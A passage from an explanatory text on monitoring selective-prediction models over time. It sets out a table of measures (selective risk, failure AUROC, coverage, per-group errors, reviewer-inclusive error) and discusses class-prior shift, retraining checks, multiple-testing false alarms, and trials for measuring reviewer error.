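4. Record every score, threshold and answer at the time of prediction, including the answers that the system withheld.
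5. When all labels are in, report each month separately, with confidence intervals.

The measures below cover the three meanings of "the gain persists".

| Measure | Labels needed | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | Accepted cases | Does the promised error limit hold? |
| Selective risk compared with error at full coverage | Accepted and rejected cases | Does rejection beat answering everything? |
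| Failure AUROC | Accepted and rejected cases | Does the score still rank errors below correct answers, so that rejection can help? |
| Coverage and number of rejections | None | Can the reviewers handle the workload? |
| Errors by class and group | Accepted and rejected cases | Do the limit and the benefit hold for everyone? |
| Total error with reviewers | All cases, plus the reviewers' decisions | Does the whole system make fewer mistakes than the model alone? |

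Measuring errors separately for each class helps explain why an overall figure has changed. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, the share of positive cases fell from 50% to 5% while the model stayed the same. F1 dropped from 0.85 to 0.36, although the model's accuracy within each class barely changed. They call an alarm caused by such a change a false alarm. But if an operator has promised to keep selective risk below a limit, a rise above that limit breaks the promise whatever the cause. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because retraining is less likely to help if the model is as accurate as before on each class.

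Results may also be worse in a given month because the cases were unusually hard. To check this, the operator can compare the model with one trained on recent data, as Ji and colleagues did. If the newer model does no better, retraining is unlikely to help. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups tested each month at the 5% level, the operator would get one false alarm a month on average even if nothing had changed. Ji and colleagues tested 1,010 tasks, so they limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

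An operator can't estimate the reviewers' error rate, the last measure in the table, from old records, because people made those decisions without the system, and a withheld prediction can affect what reviewers decide. The operator therefore has to measure it in a trial where reviewers see the system's rejections and work under the expected caseload.
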